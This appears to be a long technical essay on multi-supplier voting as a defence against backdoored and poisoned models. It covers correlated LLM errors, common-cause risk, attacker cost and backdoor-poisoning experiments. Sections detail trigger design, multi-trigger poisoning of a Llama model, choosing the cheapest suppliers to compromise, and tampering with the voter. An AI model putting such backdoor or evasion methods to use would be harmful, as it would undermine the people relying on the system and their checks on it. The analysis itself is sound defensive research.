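Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with the measure

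$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the agreement they observed, taking into account how much probability each model gives to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independence would give. They compared 130 models, matching each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that $\kappa_p$ rose with accuracy. Harder questions showed only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to account for the trend. The cause remains open.

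Another way to express the overlap is to ask how many independent models a panel is worth. If $N$ models each estimate a number and their errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging them reduces the random error as much as averaging this many independent models would:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, averaging thirty models is equivalent to averaging 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise that figure above 1.7. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than the rest. Large models from competing companies can be even more correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions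 had a mean correlation of 0.771, whereas human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines voting instead of averaging, and estimates that a panel of nine language models grading other models' answers is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models on 305 four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all fifteen scored 0.843, lower than each of the top four models alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the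 time on average. The models that answered most alike were similar in ability, but not necessarily from the same company. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help holds only in comparison with the best model. The vote clearly beat the average model, which scored only about 0.75. But if fifteen models with that average accuracy had erred independently, their majority would have been correct about 98% of the time, well above what the vote achieved. Some of the shared errors came from flaws in the test, since a few questions concerned a document that the models had not received and one had a misprinted answer.

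*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that the best panel of models of a given size consists of the most accurate ones if their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a panel from different model families can do better even if its average accuracy is lower.

A buyer worried about backdoors also has a reason to accept a panel that scores below its best member, because the model that does best on an ordinary test may be the compromised one, and its score would not reveal that. In the Colombian test, replacing Gemini with the full panel would have lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much protection the vote gives against a compromised version, which cannot be determined from error correlations alone.

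### When an attacker chooses the input

These studies all count accidental errors on inputs from a random generator or a question bank. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, stress that a reliability figure holds only for a particular mix of inputs. An attacker replaces that mix with inputs that contain the trigger.

This makes accidental errors more dangerous than their average rate suggests, because the attacker can also choose where to put the trigger. Suppose classifier A is compromised and the other two are honest. As in the earlier case, 2% of signs are hard and half of all honest classifiers misread them. Suppose also that every misreading is "speed limit", the attacker's target. If the sticker is on a randomly chosen stop sign, the chance that at least one honest classifier agrees with A is only 1.5%. If the attacker puts it on a hard sign,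 such as a stop sign half hidden by a branch, the chance is 75%.

Low correlation between two models' failures on ordinary tests is no evidence against a shared backdoor, because the tests may never trigger it. The mean and variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula are averages over the inputs that turn up in use, and stop signs with a yellow square have almost no weight in them. Suppose A and B carry the same backdoor, and one ordinary picture in a billion happens to contain the trigger. A test on a million pictures would have about a 0.1% chance of including even one. The measured correlation between A and B would almost certainly be the same as without the backdoor, and might well be close to zero. Yet both classifiers would read "speed limit" if someone put the yellow square on a stop sign. With the signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, no feasible number of test queries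 would reveal the backdoor.

Testing has a similar limit even for accidental faults. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently at the failure rates life-critical software requires. Flight-control software in airliners is usually required to have a failure probability of at most one in a billion per hour, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

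High correlation doesn't prove a shared backdoor either. The students in Virginia and Irvine made overlapping errors with no saboteur among them, and hard inputs or similar training data can produce the same overlap between models without backdoors. But Kim and colleagues found a very close overlap between Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer. Both models were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. The researchers knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two. A buyer who saw this much overlap between supposedly independent versions would have good reason to ask both suppliers whether one model was built from the other.

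## How far does voting lower the chance that a backdoor succeeds?

Suppose each of the carmaker's three suppliers has a 5% chance of delivering a backdoored sign classifier. This figure, like the other probabilities and costs in the worked examples, is invented because suppliers' real rates of sabotage are unknown. The arithmetic still shows how protection grows with the number of versions and where it stops growing.

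### Independent suppliers and a shared cause

If a backdoor at one supplier makes a backdoor at another no more likely, the chance that at least two of the three versions carry one is

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3 = 0.007125+0.000125 = 0.00725 \qquad (p=0.05)$$

This is about a seventh of the risk of relying on a single supplier. For any odd number of versions $n$, a majority needs $m=(n+1)/2$ of them, and the chance that backdoored versions form one is

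$$M_n(p)=\sum_{k=m}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The chance that a backdoor succeeds is 0.00116 with five versions and 0.00019 with seven. Each extra pair of suppliers cuts this chance by a factor of about six, so under these assumptions a buyer could make it as small as they liked by adding more.

Reliability engineers learned to distrust such figures, because one flood or one badly written maintenance procedure can disable several components at once. The most common correction is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, it divides each component's risk of failure into a share $\beta$ from causes that disable every component together and a remainder that is independent.

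Let a tenth of each version's 5% come from a shared cause, such as a poisoned dataset that all the suppliers use. The shared cause then has probability $\beta p = 0.005$, and each version keeps a separate risk of 0.045. The attacker gets a majority if the shared cause occurs or, when it doesn't, if enough versions acquire backdoors separately:

$$P=\beta p+(1-\beta p)\,M_n\big((1-\beta)p\big)$$

For three versions this gives $0.005+0.995\times0.00589\approx0.0109$.

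| Versions | Backdoors needed for a majority | No shared cause | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.00725 | 0.0109 | 0.0185 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.00116 | 0.0058 | 0.0154 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.00019 | 0.0051 | 0.0150 |
| Unlimited | Over half | 0 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

The risk cannot fall below $\beta p$ because that term does not depend on $n$. Adding versions does not protect against a cause that affects all of them. Voting can therefore cut the risk by at most a factor of $1/\beta$, which is ten when $\beta$ is 0.1, and five versions already cut it by a factor of 8.6. A carmaker with five suppliers that pays for two more lowers its risk from 0.0058 to 0.0051. If the same money halved $\beta$ instead, the risk with five suppliers would fall to 0.0035.

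No one knows how large $\beta$ is for companies that train models. Engineers use checklists to estimate it for industrial safety equipment. The checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 has 37 questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity and staff training, and yields values of 1% to 10% for sensors. An older checklist yields values from about 0.1% to 30%. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the standard's scores look arbitrary and that many of its questions are hard to answer, even for the designers.

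The model also assumes that a shared cause affects every version. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) notes that the model ignores every case between one failure and total failure, and reserves it for situations with little data. Those cases matter a great deal to a two-of-three vote, because a poisoned dataset that only two suppliers use is enough to swing it. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a refinement that redefines $\beta$ as the chance that a second component fails once one has failed. It sets the chance that a third then fails at one half, based on expert judgement. Because any of three pairs can now fail together, the shared term for a two-of-three vote doubles, from 0.005 to 0.010 in the carmaker's case. With five versions the multiplier falls from 2 to 1.6, so extra versions do reduce the shared term, though slowly.

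Different company names are weak evidence of a low $\beta$. The NRC's handbook warns that "a different manufacturer does not necessarily constitute a different design". It also describes a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, where the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. The plant had two kinds of pump so that one could back up the other, but both contained a similar part.

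### Why a majority of backdoors may still not be enough

The calculation so far counts only how many versions are backdoored. For an attack to succeed, one party also has to know the triggers of enough versions and fit them all into a single input, and the backdoors have to produce the same wrong answer. The triggers can differ, since one stop sign can carry two stickers as long as neither covers the other. Each backdoor also has to respond to its trigger. If two backdoors each respond on 90% of signs, independently of each other, both respond on 81%.

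Triggers seem to work in combination. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, blended several well-known image triggers into one picture, and the attack was effective. But their model was trained on the blended pattern, so the experiment doesn't show how two models would behave if each responded to only one of the original triggers.

A trigger also doesn't have to match exactly to work. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained a small Llama language model to misclassify texts containing the phrase "James Bond". The full phrase succeeded 87% of the time and "James" alone 43%, while a neutral name produced the same wrong answer about 20% of the time. When the training data also contained similar two-word triggers, "James" alone succeeded 71% of the time. The original case for voting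 assumes, among other things, that separate attackers are unlikely to pick the same trigger. These results weaken that premise, because two attackers with similar tastes might pick triggers that partly work on each other's models.

Let $c$ be the chance that separately planted backdoors turn out to be compatible and in the hands of one party. It multiplies only the second term of the formula:

$$P_{\text{attack}}=\beta p+c\,(1-\beta p)\,M_n\big((1-\beta)p\big)$$

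With $c=0.1$ and three versions, incompatible triggers lower the risk from 0.0109 to 0.0056. The risk can't drop much further, because a shared cause typically plants the same trigger and target in every version, and whoever planted them knows both. Like extra suppliers, incompatible triggers reduce only the risk from backdoors planted independently.

The value of $c$ depends on who is attacking. Someone who compromises both A and B will give them the same sticker and the same target, so $c$ is close to 1. Two attackers who work independently, with one supplier each, can each activate only one version, and the other versions outvote it.

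The result changes if those two attackers poison the same dataset. In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021), several attackers contributed pictures to a common training set, each with a private trigger made of randomly placed coloured pixels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, a lone attacker succeeded 92.5% of the time. The average success rate fell to 45.4% with two attackers, 22.3% with five and 12.7% with ten. The researchers call this backfiring. When one of five attackers doubled its share of poisoned pictures, its own rate rose from 10% to 53% and the average for the other four fell from 13% to 4%. When all five poisoned 90% of what they contributed, each succeeded only 7% or 8% of the time. Attackers did worse when they chose different targets.

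Some of the decline comes from the design of the experiment. The attackers together always supplied 60% of the data, so when there were five, each contributed a fifth as much as a lone attacker would. Later results are less encouraging for the defender. Li and colleagues put ten established triggers into CIFAR-10 at once, each in 1% of the pictures. The triggers succeeded 98.5% of the time on average when they shared a target, and 86.4% when their targets were assigned at random. Reducing the poisoning to 0.02% of the pictures per trigger lowered the shared-target average to 33%. Sivapiromrat and colleagues found that when three triggers were put in one language model, each had a success rate within about two percentage points of its rate when used alone.

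When Li and colleagues trained one model on a series of triggers, the order affected how well the triggers worked. The success rate of a single-pixel trigger fell from 92% to 41% after the model learned the next trigger, and to 2% after it learned the one following. But a different trigger, which had dropped to 45%, returned to 100% when the model later learned one that looked like it.

So a buyer cannot count on attackers to spoil one another's work. Such interference would not occur between separate suppliers' models anyway, because backdoors in different models do not compete for the same training data. Datta and colleagues did not test attackers who cooperate, but argued that cooperation would be fragile, since each attacker gains by betraying the others. A vote across suppliers may reverse that incentive, because an attacker who controls only one version of three needs a partner who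 controls another before either has anything worth selling.

### The cheapest majority

Treating each compromise as an independent chance event suits untargeted threats, such as a poisoner who uploads bad pictures without knowing who will train on them, or a dishonest supplier acting alone. It suits a deliberate attacker much less. Someone who wants this carmaker's cars to ignore stop signs, and knows that two votes are needed, has no reason to stop after compromising one supplier. If there is a 5% chance that such a person exists and can carry out both break-ins, the risk with three versions is still 5%.

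The useful quantity here is the cost of the cheapest winning set of versions:

$$C=\min_{|S|\ge m} c(S)$$

where $c(S)$ is the cost of planting compatible backdoors in every version in the set $S$. Say it costs \$1 million to compromise A, \$200,000 to compromise B and \$50,000 to compromise C. A single-model system built on A would cost the attacker \$1 million. The three-version system costs \$250,000, because the attacker ignores A and goes for the other two. Further spending on A's security adds nothing, whereas bringing C up to B's standard raises the price to \$400,000.

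Adding suppliers can even make the attack cheaper. If the carmaker brings in two small firms that each cost \$60,000 to compromise, the attacker now needs three of the five versions, and the cheapest three cost \$170,000 in total. The binomial formula would still give the attack a lower chance of success, because it assigns every supplier the same 5% probability. A shared cause reduces the cost even more. If \$10,000 worth of poisoned pictures reaches any three of the five suppliers, the attacker can compromise the whole system for \$10,000.

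A buyer can make the attack harder by choosing suppliers at random, as the 2020 survey that proposed voting suggested for pretrained models. Suppose the carmaker draws three of ten comparable suppliers after the attacker has committed. An attacker who has compromised two of the ten has a one in fifteen chance that both are drawn, and would need to compromise five to have an even chance of controlling a majority of the three. The benefit disappears if the attacker can wait until the contracts are signed and then compromise the chosen suppliers, or if all ten suppliers rely on the same data.

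### Majority, unanimity or a veto

A stricter voting rule makes it harder for backdoored versions to force a wrong action but easier for them to block a right one. How strict a unanimity rule is depends on what the car does when the versions disagree, because a single version can trigger that response by dissenting, whether the response is to stop or to drive on. The table gives the chance that enough versions are backdoored to cause each kind of harm, assuming three independent suppliers, each with a 5% chance of delivering a backdoored version.

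| Rule | Drives through a stop sign | Stops without need |
|---|---|---|
| Majority decides | 2 backdoors: 0.00725 | 2 backdoors: 0.00725 |
| Any version can stop the car | 3 backdoors: 0.000125 | 1 backdoor: 0.143 |
| All must agree before it stops | 1 backdoor: 0.143 | 3 backdoors: 0.000125 |

The 0.143 is $1-0.95^3$, the chance that at least one of three suppliers is bad, and with a veto any one supplier can paralyse the system. That chance is nearly three times the 0.05 for a single supplier, and it grows with every version added, reaching 0.30 with seven.

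Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the two kinds of harm. Moving from a majority to a veto lowers the chance of a wrong "go" by $3p^2(1-p)$ and raises the chance of a needless stop by $3p(1-p)^2$. The veto is better when

$$\frac{\text{harm of a wrong go}}{\text{harm of a needless stop}}>\frac{1-p}{p}$$

which at 5% means a ratio above 19. Running a stop sign at a busy junction may well be more than nineteen times as bad as a pointless halt on an empty street. On a motorway the halt could kill someone. A bank that uses three models to approve loans can send every disputed application to a human at modest cost, so there a veto makes sense, at least until an attacker triggers so many disputes that the staff start waving them through.

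A shared cause weakens the case for requiring unanimity. With independent suppliers, backdoors are 58 times as likely to subvert a majority vote as a unanimous one (0.00725 against 0.000125). With $\beta=0.1$, they are only about twice as likely to do so (0.0109 against 0.0051). Under unanimity, the chance that some supplier can block the car is still about 0.13. Honest mistakes add to this drawback, because three classifiers that are each right on 90% of signs and err independently are all right on only 73%.

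The voting rule can vary with the output. Gao and colleagues scored each misreading of a traffic sign by its probability times its severity. Reading a limit of 20 as 70 is dangerous, but confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing matters little because both signs tell the driver to take care. A voter could likewise accept a lower speed limit if any one version reports it, but accept a higher one only if all three agree. An attacker who controlled only one version could then make the car slow down but not speed up.

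Some voting systems add up the versions' confidence scores instead of counting labels, a method called soft voting. Gao and colleagues note that these scores may be a poor guide to whether a model is right. Backdoors are a worse problem than poor calibration, because a compromised version can output whatever score suits the attacker. Suppose A is compromised and gives "speed limit" 0.99, while B and C are clean and each give "stop" 0.6 and "speed limit" 0.4. The totals are 1.79 for "speed limit" and 1.21 for "stop", so A overrides two versions that were both right. Counting labels would limit each supplier to one vote, and "stop" would win two to one.

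Nagao and Machida give a floor for the reliability of voting as well as the ceiling. The floor is the share of cases in which every version is right. The gap between the floor and the ceiling consists of inputs on which some versions are right and others are wrong, so the choice of voting rule matters only for those inputs.

### Taking over the voter

All of this takes the voter for granted. If someone can alter it, they need no supplier at all. With $v$ as the chance of a compromised voter, the risk becomes

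$$P_{\text{system}}=v+(1-v)P$$

With three versions and $\beta=0.1$, the chance that a backdoor succeeds is 0.060 if the voter is as risky as a supplier ($v=0.05$). The carmaker would be safer using one model without a vote, which carries a risk of 0.05. The suppliers remain the main concern only if $v$ is below about 0.011.

The voter can fail through ordinary faults as well as sabotage. *Pattern-based Modeling of High-Performance Computing Resilience* (2017) includes a separate term in its reliability formula for N-version systems for the probability that the voter fails to select the correct result when at least two versions have produced it.

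Comparing three labels takes only a few lines of code, which several people can read and check, whereas nobody can check a neural network that way. The software around those lines is larger. *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) calls the program that runs the versions a complex component, which has to run the vote, give all the versions consistent inputs, keep them in step and enforce time limits. An attacker could exploit any of these duties. An attacker who controls the inputs can send the stickered picture to A and an older picture, from before the sign came into view, to B and C. An attacker who controls the timing can hold back the answers from B and C until the deadline passes, so that A alone determines the result if the voter decides on the answers it has.

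Using different models tends to make the voting software larger. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) compares two identical networks, whose outputs should match exactly, with two different ones, and observes that using different networks often makes the voter more complex. Classifiers from three companies may use different label sets and picture sizes, and someone has to write code to reconcile them. The same team will often write this code for all three, so the versions have one more thing in common.

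### One backdoor and one fooled model

An attacker with one backdoored version can win the vote without compromising a second if they can fool the second with an adversarial example. The attacker puts A's trigger on the sign, then adds a pattern that makes B or C classify the sign as "speed limit". The vote is then two to one for the attacker, although only one supplier did anything wrong.

To see the size of the effect, let $a$ be the chance that the added pattern makes an honest version give the attacker's answer. Each version then gives that answer with probability $r=p+(1-p)a$, either because it has a backdoor or because the pattern fools it. With $p=0.05$ and $a=0.1$, $r$ is 0.145, and the two-of-three risk is

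$$3r^2-2r^3\approx0.057$$

This is about eight times the 0.00725 for backdoors alone. The chance for a single model would be 0.145, so voting still helps, but much less than the backdoor calculation suggests. The formula also assumes that a pattern that fools B is no more likely than any other to fool C, and research on adversarial examples contradicts that.

Such inputs often transfer from one model to others. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that this happens even when the models have different training sets and learning algorithms, and that a pattern designed to fool five models at once is more likely to fool a sixth. The attacker can therefore practise on public models without access to B or C. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) offers a geometric reason. The alterations that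 fool a model span a space of about 25 dimensions, and two different models share a significant fraction of that space. The paper also constructs cases where transfer does not occur, and concludes that defences against it may be possible.

For a vote, though, it isn't enough that B goes wrong. It has to go wrong in the same way as A. Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, make this point about ensembles in general: if an altered input leads two models to different wrong answers, their disagreement gives it away. They measure the overlap between $n$ models by comparing how often an attack makes all of them give the same wrong answer with what independence would predict:

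$$CR=\frac{A(\text{all models, same wrong answer})}{A(f_1)\,A(f_2)\cdots A(f_n)}$$

Here $A(f_i)$ is the attack's success rate against model $i$ alone. If the attack fools each of three models on 30% of the altered inputs, and their errors are independent, it should fool all three at once on 2.7%. If it fooled all three on 10%, $CR$ would be about 3.7. A backdoor distorts this measure because a backdoored model, once triggered, gives the attacker's chosen answer with a success rate close to 1. The attacker then needs only one honest model to give the same answer to win two of the three votes.

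The evidence on whether models make the same mistake is mixed, and most of it is old. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites a large study in which examples aimed at a chosen wrong answer did not transfer between architectures at all. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), another survey, reports that examples aimed at any wrong answer transfer much better than those aimed at a chosen one. It also reports that attackers can make examples aimed at a chosen answer transfer by designing them against several models together. Adam and Speciel likewise say that targeting an ensemble makes models share the intended mistake much more often.

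*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) describes a "same mistake effect". When a picture altered to cause any wrong label, rather than a particular one, fools two models, they tend to give the same wrong label, even with 1,000 labels available. Instead of choosing the answer in advance, an attacker could find out which mistake honest models tend to make on a certain sign and have the backdoor in A produce it. This only works if the attacker can use that mistake. If honest models tend to misread stop signs as yield signs, the attack would only make the car give way, which may not be worth the effort.

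Ordinary diversity gives limited protection against this. Adam and Speciel expect that, for separately trained models, any random small change to an input has about an even chance of lowering each model's confidence in the right answer. With three models, about one direction in eight would lower all three. An attacker who computes the direction needs only one that works, and an attacker who already controls A only has to fool the other two. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2019), in *n-ML*, judged that earlier N-version defences were often vulnerable because they relied on different architectures, training sets or developers but trained each model in the standard way. Gao and colleagues had more encouraging results, with a three-network vote holding up better than single networks against two common attacks.

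*n-ML* addresses this by training the versions to make different mistakes. Before training, the researchers randomly reshuffle the categories for each version so that no category stays in its place. If a picture has been altered to make ordinary networks label it "bird", one version might be trained to label it "ship" and another to label it something else. All versions still learn to label unaltered pictures correctly. If too few versions agree, the system treats the input as an attack. On CIFAR-10, the defence stopped every altered picture when the attacker was unaware of it and had targeted ordinary networks at one standard strength. Accuracy on clean pictures was 94.5%, compared with 95.4% for the best single network.

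Neither experiment gave the attacker a backdoored version to start from, which would have given the attacker one of the votes. The *n-ML* method is also poorly suited to separate suppliers, because someone has to give every supplier a set of altered pictures and a reshuffling to learn, and whoever prepares those pictures could poison all the versions at once.

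## What happened in experiments where some of the voting models were compromised?

The risk calculations for three or five suppliers assume that honest versions outvote a compromised one. Researchers have tested this by compromising some members of a voting group and counting how often the attacker wins. The experiment closest to the carmaker's situation is in *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022).

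### Twenty data owners with one vote each

Chaudhari and colleagues studied organisations that want to train a model together without showing one another their data. These organisations can use secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic protocols in which several servers compute a result without any of them seeing the inputs. The servers train one joint model on everyone's data, but they cannot inspect that data, so any poisoned data is hidden from them.

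In SafeNet, each owner trains a model on its own data and hands over the model. The servers run all the models on each input and take a majority vote. A dishonest owner therefore controls one vote, whereas under joint training its pictures could influence the single shared model.

In the main experiment, 20 owners shared a collection of handwritten 1s and 7s. The trigger was a white pixel in the top left corner, and the attacker wanted triggered 1s to be classified as 7s. The researchers repeated the attack with all ten digits, and with pictures of clothing divided among ten owners, where the attacker wanted triggered T-shirts to be classified as trousers. The table gives the results with one compromised owner.

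| Task | Owners | Attack success, joint model | Attack success, vote | Accuracy, joint model | Accuracy, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 20 | 100% | 0% | about 99% | about 99% |
| All ten digits | 20 | 100% | 4% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| Clothing | 10 | 100% | 0% | 84.1% | 84.4% |

Voting lowered accuracy very little on these tasks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it scored 62.8%, against 65% for a network tuned on the combined data. Voting takes more computation because every model has to run on every input. One private prediction for the clothing task took 26 milliseconds on average, compared with 3.5 for the joint model.

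With the 1s and 7s, the attack success rate stayed at 0% as the number of compromised owners rose from one to nine, the most that a majority vote among 20 can withstand. This required the eleven honest models to be right almost every time, since the attacker would have had eleven votes if two of them had misread the same triggered 1 as a 7. They could be that accurate because 1s and 7s are easy to tell apart. For all ten digits, Chaudhari and colleagues calculated that the success rate could approach 50% if a worst-case attacker chose a different set of nine owners for each picture and altered their models at will. On the clothing task, the vote withstood the backdoor with up to four of the ten owners compromised.

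Difficult pictures were a weak point. In a separate attack without a trigger, a dishonest owner mislabelled particular pictures so that the system would later get them wrong. When the attacker chose clothing pictures that were hard to classify, and one owner in ten was compromised, the attack succeeded on 32% of them despite the vote. Some of these errors were ordinary mistakes, since the honest models were already unsure of these pictures.

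SafeNet also filters out inaccurate models. Each owner sets aside a tenth of its data, and the servers test every model on the combined sample and exclude any that score below a threshold. This stops an attacker from submitting a model that always gives the wrong answer, and it removes models from honest owners whose data were unsuitable. It does not catch a well-made backdoor. The attackers in the experiment trained their models on clean pictures as well as triggered ones so that the models would pass the test.

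Honest models can also disagree because their owners have different kinds of data. The researchers varied how unevenly the clothing categories were divided among the owners. The vote still worked when the division was considerably uneven, but it failed when each owner had pictures from only a few categories. The honest models then rarely agreed, so a few compromised votes could decide the result. The models' average score on the shared test sample was 17%, low enough for the owners to notice the problem before putting the system into use. A carmaker could have a milder version of this problem if one supplier had photographed only motorways and another only villages.

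All the owners in each test used the same type of model and the same training code, and in most tests the researchers split one public dataset among them. Real suppliers would differ more. The researchers also chose how many owners to compromise, so the results don't show how often an attacker could get control of nine organisations out of twenty.

### How many compromised votes can a majority absorb?

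Chaudhari and colleagues derived a limit on the number of compromised owners. Suppose there are $m$ models, $t$ of them are compromised and always wrong, and each honest model is wrong at most a share $p$ of the time. The honest models contribute about $(m-t)p$ wrong votes on average. The total, $t+(m-t)p$, has to stay below $m/2$, which gives

$$t<\frac{m(1-2p)}{2(1-p)}$$

With 20 models, the vote can tolerate eight compromised ones if the uncompromised models are wrong 10% of the time, but only five if they are wrong 30% of the time. With three models and a 10% error rate, it can tolerate one.

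Staying below this limit makes a correct vote likely, but the probability depends on the number of models. With 20 models, four of them compromised and 10% errors, the theorem guarantees that the vote is right about 92% of the time, leaving aside a small chance that the filter removes an honest model. The exact probability is 99.7%. For the carmaker's three versions with one compromised, the theorem guarantees only 12%, which is nearly useless, while a direct calculation gives 81%, the chance that both honest versions are right. These figures all assume that honest models err independently, which the measurements of shared errors contradict.

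A different guarantee applies to one input at a time and does not depend on that assumption. If 14 of 20 models answer "stop" and 6 answer "speed limit", changing three votes leaves "stop" ahead 11 to 9, and changing a fourth produces a tie. The answer is therefore certified against three compromised models, whatever those models do. With three suppliers, a 3–0 vote is certified against one compromised version and a 2–1 vote against none. The carmaker could program the car to act normally on unanimous readings and more cautiously on split ones.

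Chaudhari and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. They argue that the vote remains robust even if nobody can detect the attack, because the attacker can poison only some of the models. They did not build an undetectable backdoor to test this, but the certificate depends only on counting votes. The argument assumes that the attacker can poison only a minority of the models.

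### Dividing one dataset among many voters

Poisoned pictures can also enter a single company's training set through the many websites and users that supply it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses voting to limit the damage. A fixed rule assigns each picture to one of $k$ groups, for example by dividing the sum of its pixel values by $k$ and taking the remainder. One classifier trains on each group, and all $k$ classifiers vote. Because the rule depends only on the picture, adding or deleting one picture changes the training of only one classifier, and so changes at most one vote.

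If the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, no set of additions and deletions up to this size can change the result:

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Suppose "stop" wins by 60 votes to 30. At worst, each added or deleted picture moves one vote from "stop" to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Fifteen such changes could produce a 45–45 tie. The answer is therefore certified against fifteen changes if the tie-breaking rule favours "stop", and against fourteen if it favours the runner-up. Altering a picture counts as a deletion and an addition, because the altered picture may land in another group, so fifteen changes cover only seven altered pictures.

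A certified answer can still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer would have been the same without the poison. Levine and Feizi therefore counted how many changes the system could withstand while still classifying at least half of the test pictures correctly.

| Pictures | Classifiers | Certified changes for half the test pictures | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one classifier |
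|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |

More classifiers allow a larger vote gap between the top two answers, but each one trains on less data. With 100 classifiers, each trained on about 390 traffic signs, or about nine of each of the 43 kinds. The votes were then so scattered that the certified number of changes to the training set fell from 20 to 4. Even 20 changes are only about 0.05% of that set.

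The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Each classifier can then learn from all the pictures while ignoring their labels, and use only the labels from its own group. With 400 classifiers, the traffic-sign system withstood 176 changed labels and was 95.8% accurate.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried the original method on a harder task, with 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 categories. One network trained on all the data classified photographs correctly 52.5% of the time. A vote among three networks, each trained on a third of the data, was correct 35.9% of the time, and a vote among sixteen was correct 18.3% of the time. Some of this loss may have occurred because the researchers saved computation by making each network narrower as the number of networks grew.

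They also planted backdoors by pasting a black square in the middle of randomly chosen training pictures and giving them all the same false label. With 32 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against the single network and 23% against the sixteen. With 384, it succeeded 98% of the time against the single network and 97% against the sixteen. Each of the sixteen groups held about 24 of those poisoned pictures, which was evidently enough to plant the backdoor in most of the networks. A trigger of one black pixel was harder to learn. With 1,281 poisoned pictures, it worked 67% of the time on the single network and 0.35% on the sixteen. Wang and Feizi attribute this gap to the smaller number of examples in each group, since a network may need a certain number of them to learn the trigger.

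Later methods get more protection from the same data. Wang and Feizi describe two that certify against more changes. Finite Aggregation lets the groups overlap in a structured way, and Run-off Election adds a second round of voting. Temporal Aggregation groups data by when it was collected, so an attacker has to start early enough and continue long enough to reach a majority.

There may be a limit to such improvements. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the best possible learning method needs $n$ clean examples to get an input right, no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of size $N$, up to a constant factor. If reading a certain sign takes 1,000 clean pictures, a set of 39,000 could tolerate no more than about 39 poisoned ones. With 39 poisoned pictures, a random sample of 1,000 contains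 one on average, so a clean sample is no longer assured. The researchers proved this only for several simplified tasks.

If the conjecture holds, voting over separate groups is already close to the best possible defence, provided each classifier learns as efficiently as possible from its share. Improving the defence then means training classifiers that need less data. Wang and colleagues did this by changing how they artificially varied the training pictures (data augmentation). This doubled the certified number of changes on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, without reducing accuracy.

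### Grouping data by who supplied it

Sorting pictures by their pixels spreads one attacker's contributions over many groups. If the company has recorded who supplied each picture, it can instead put all of a contributor's labels into one group, so that a dishonest contributor can mislead only one classifier. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (Dawson, Umer and Polikar, 2022) tested this with five contributors. Each classifier learned labels from one contributor and used the other four contributors' pictures without labels. Every classifier still trained on stickered pictures, but a dishonest contributor's false labels, which link the sticker to the wrong class, reached only one classifier.

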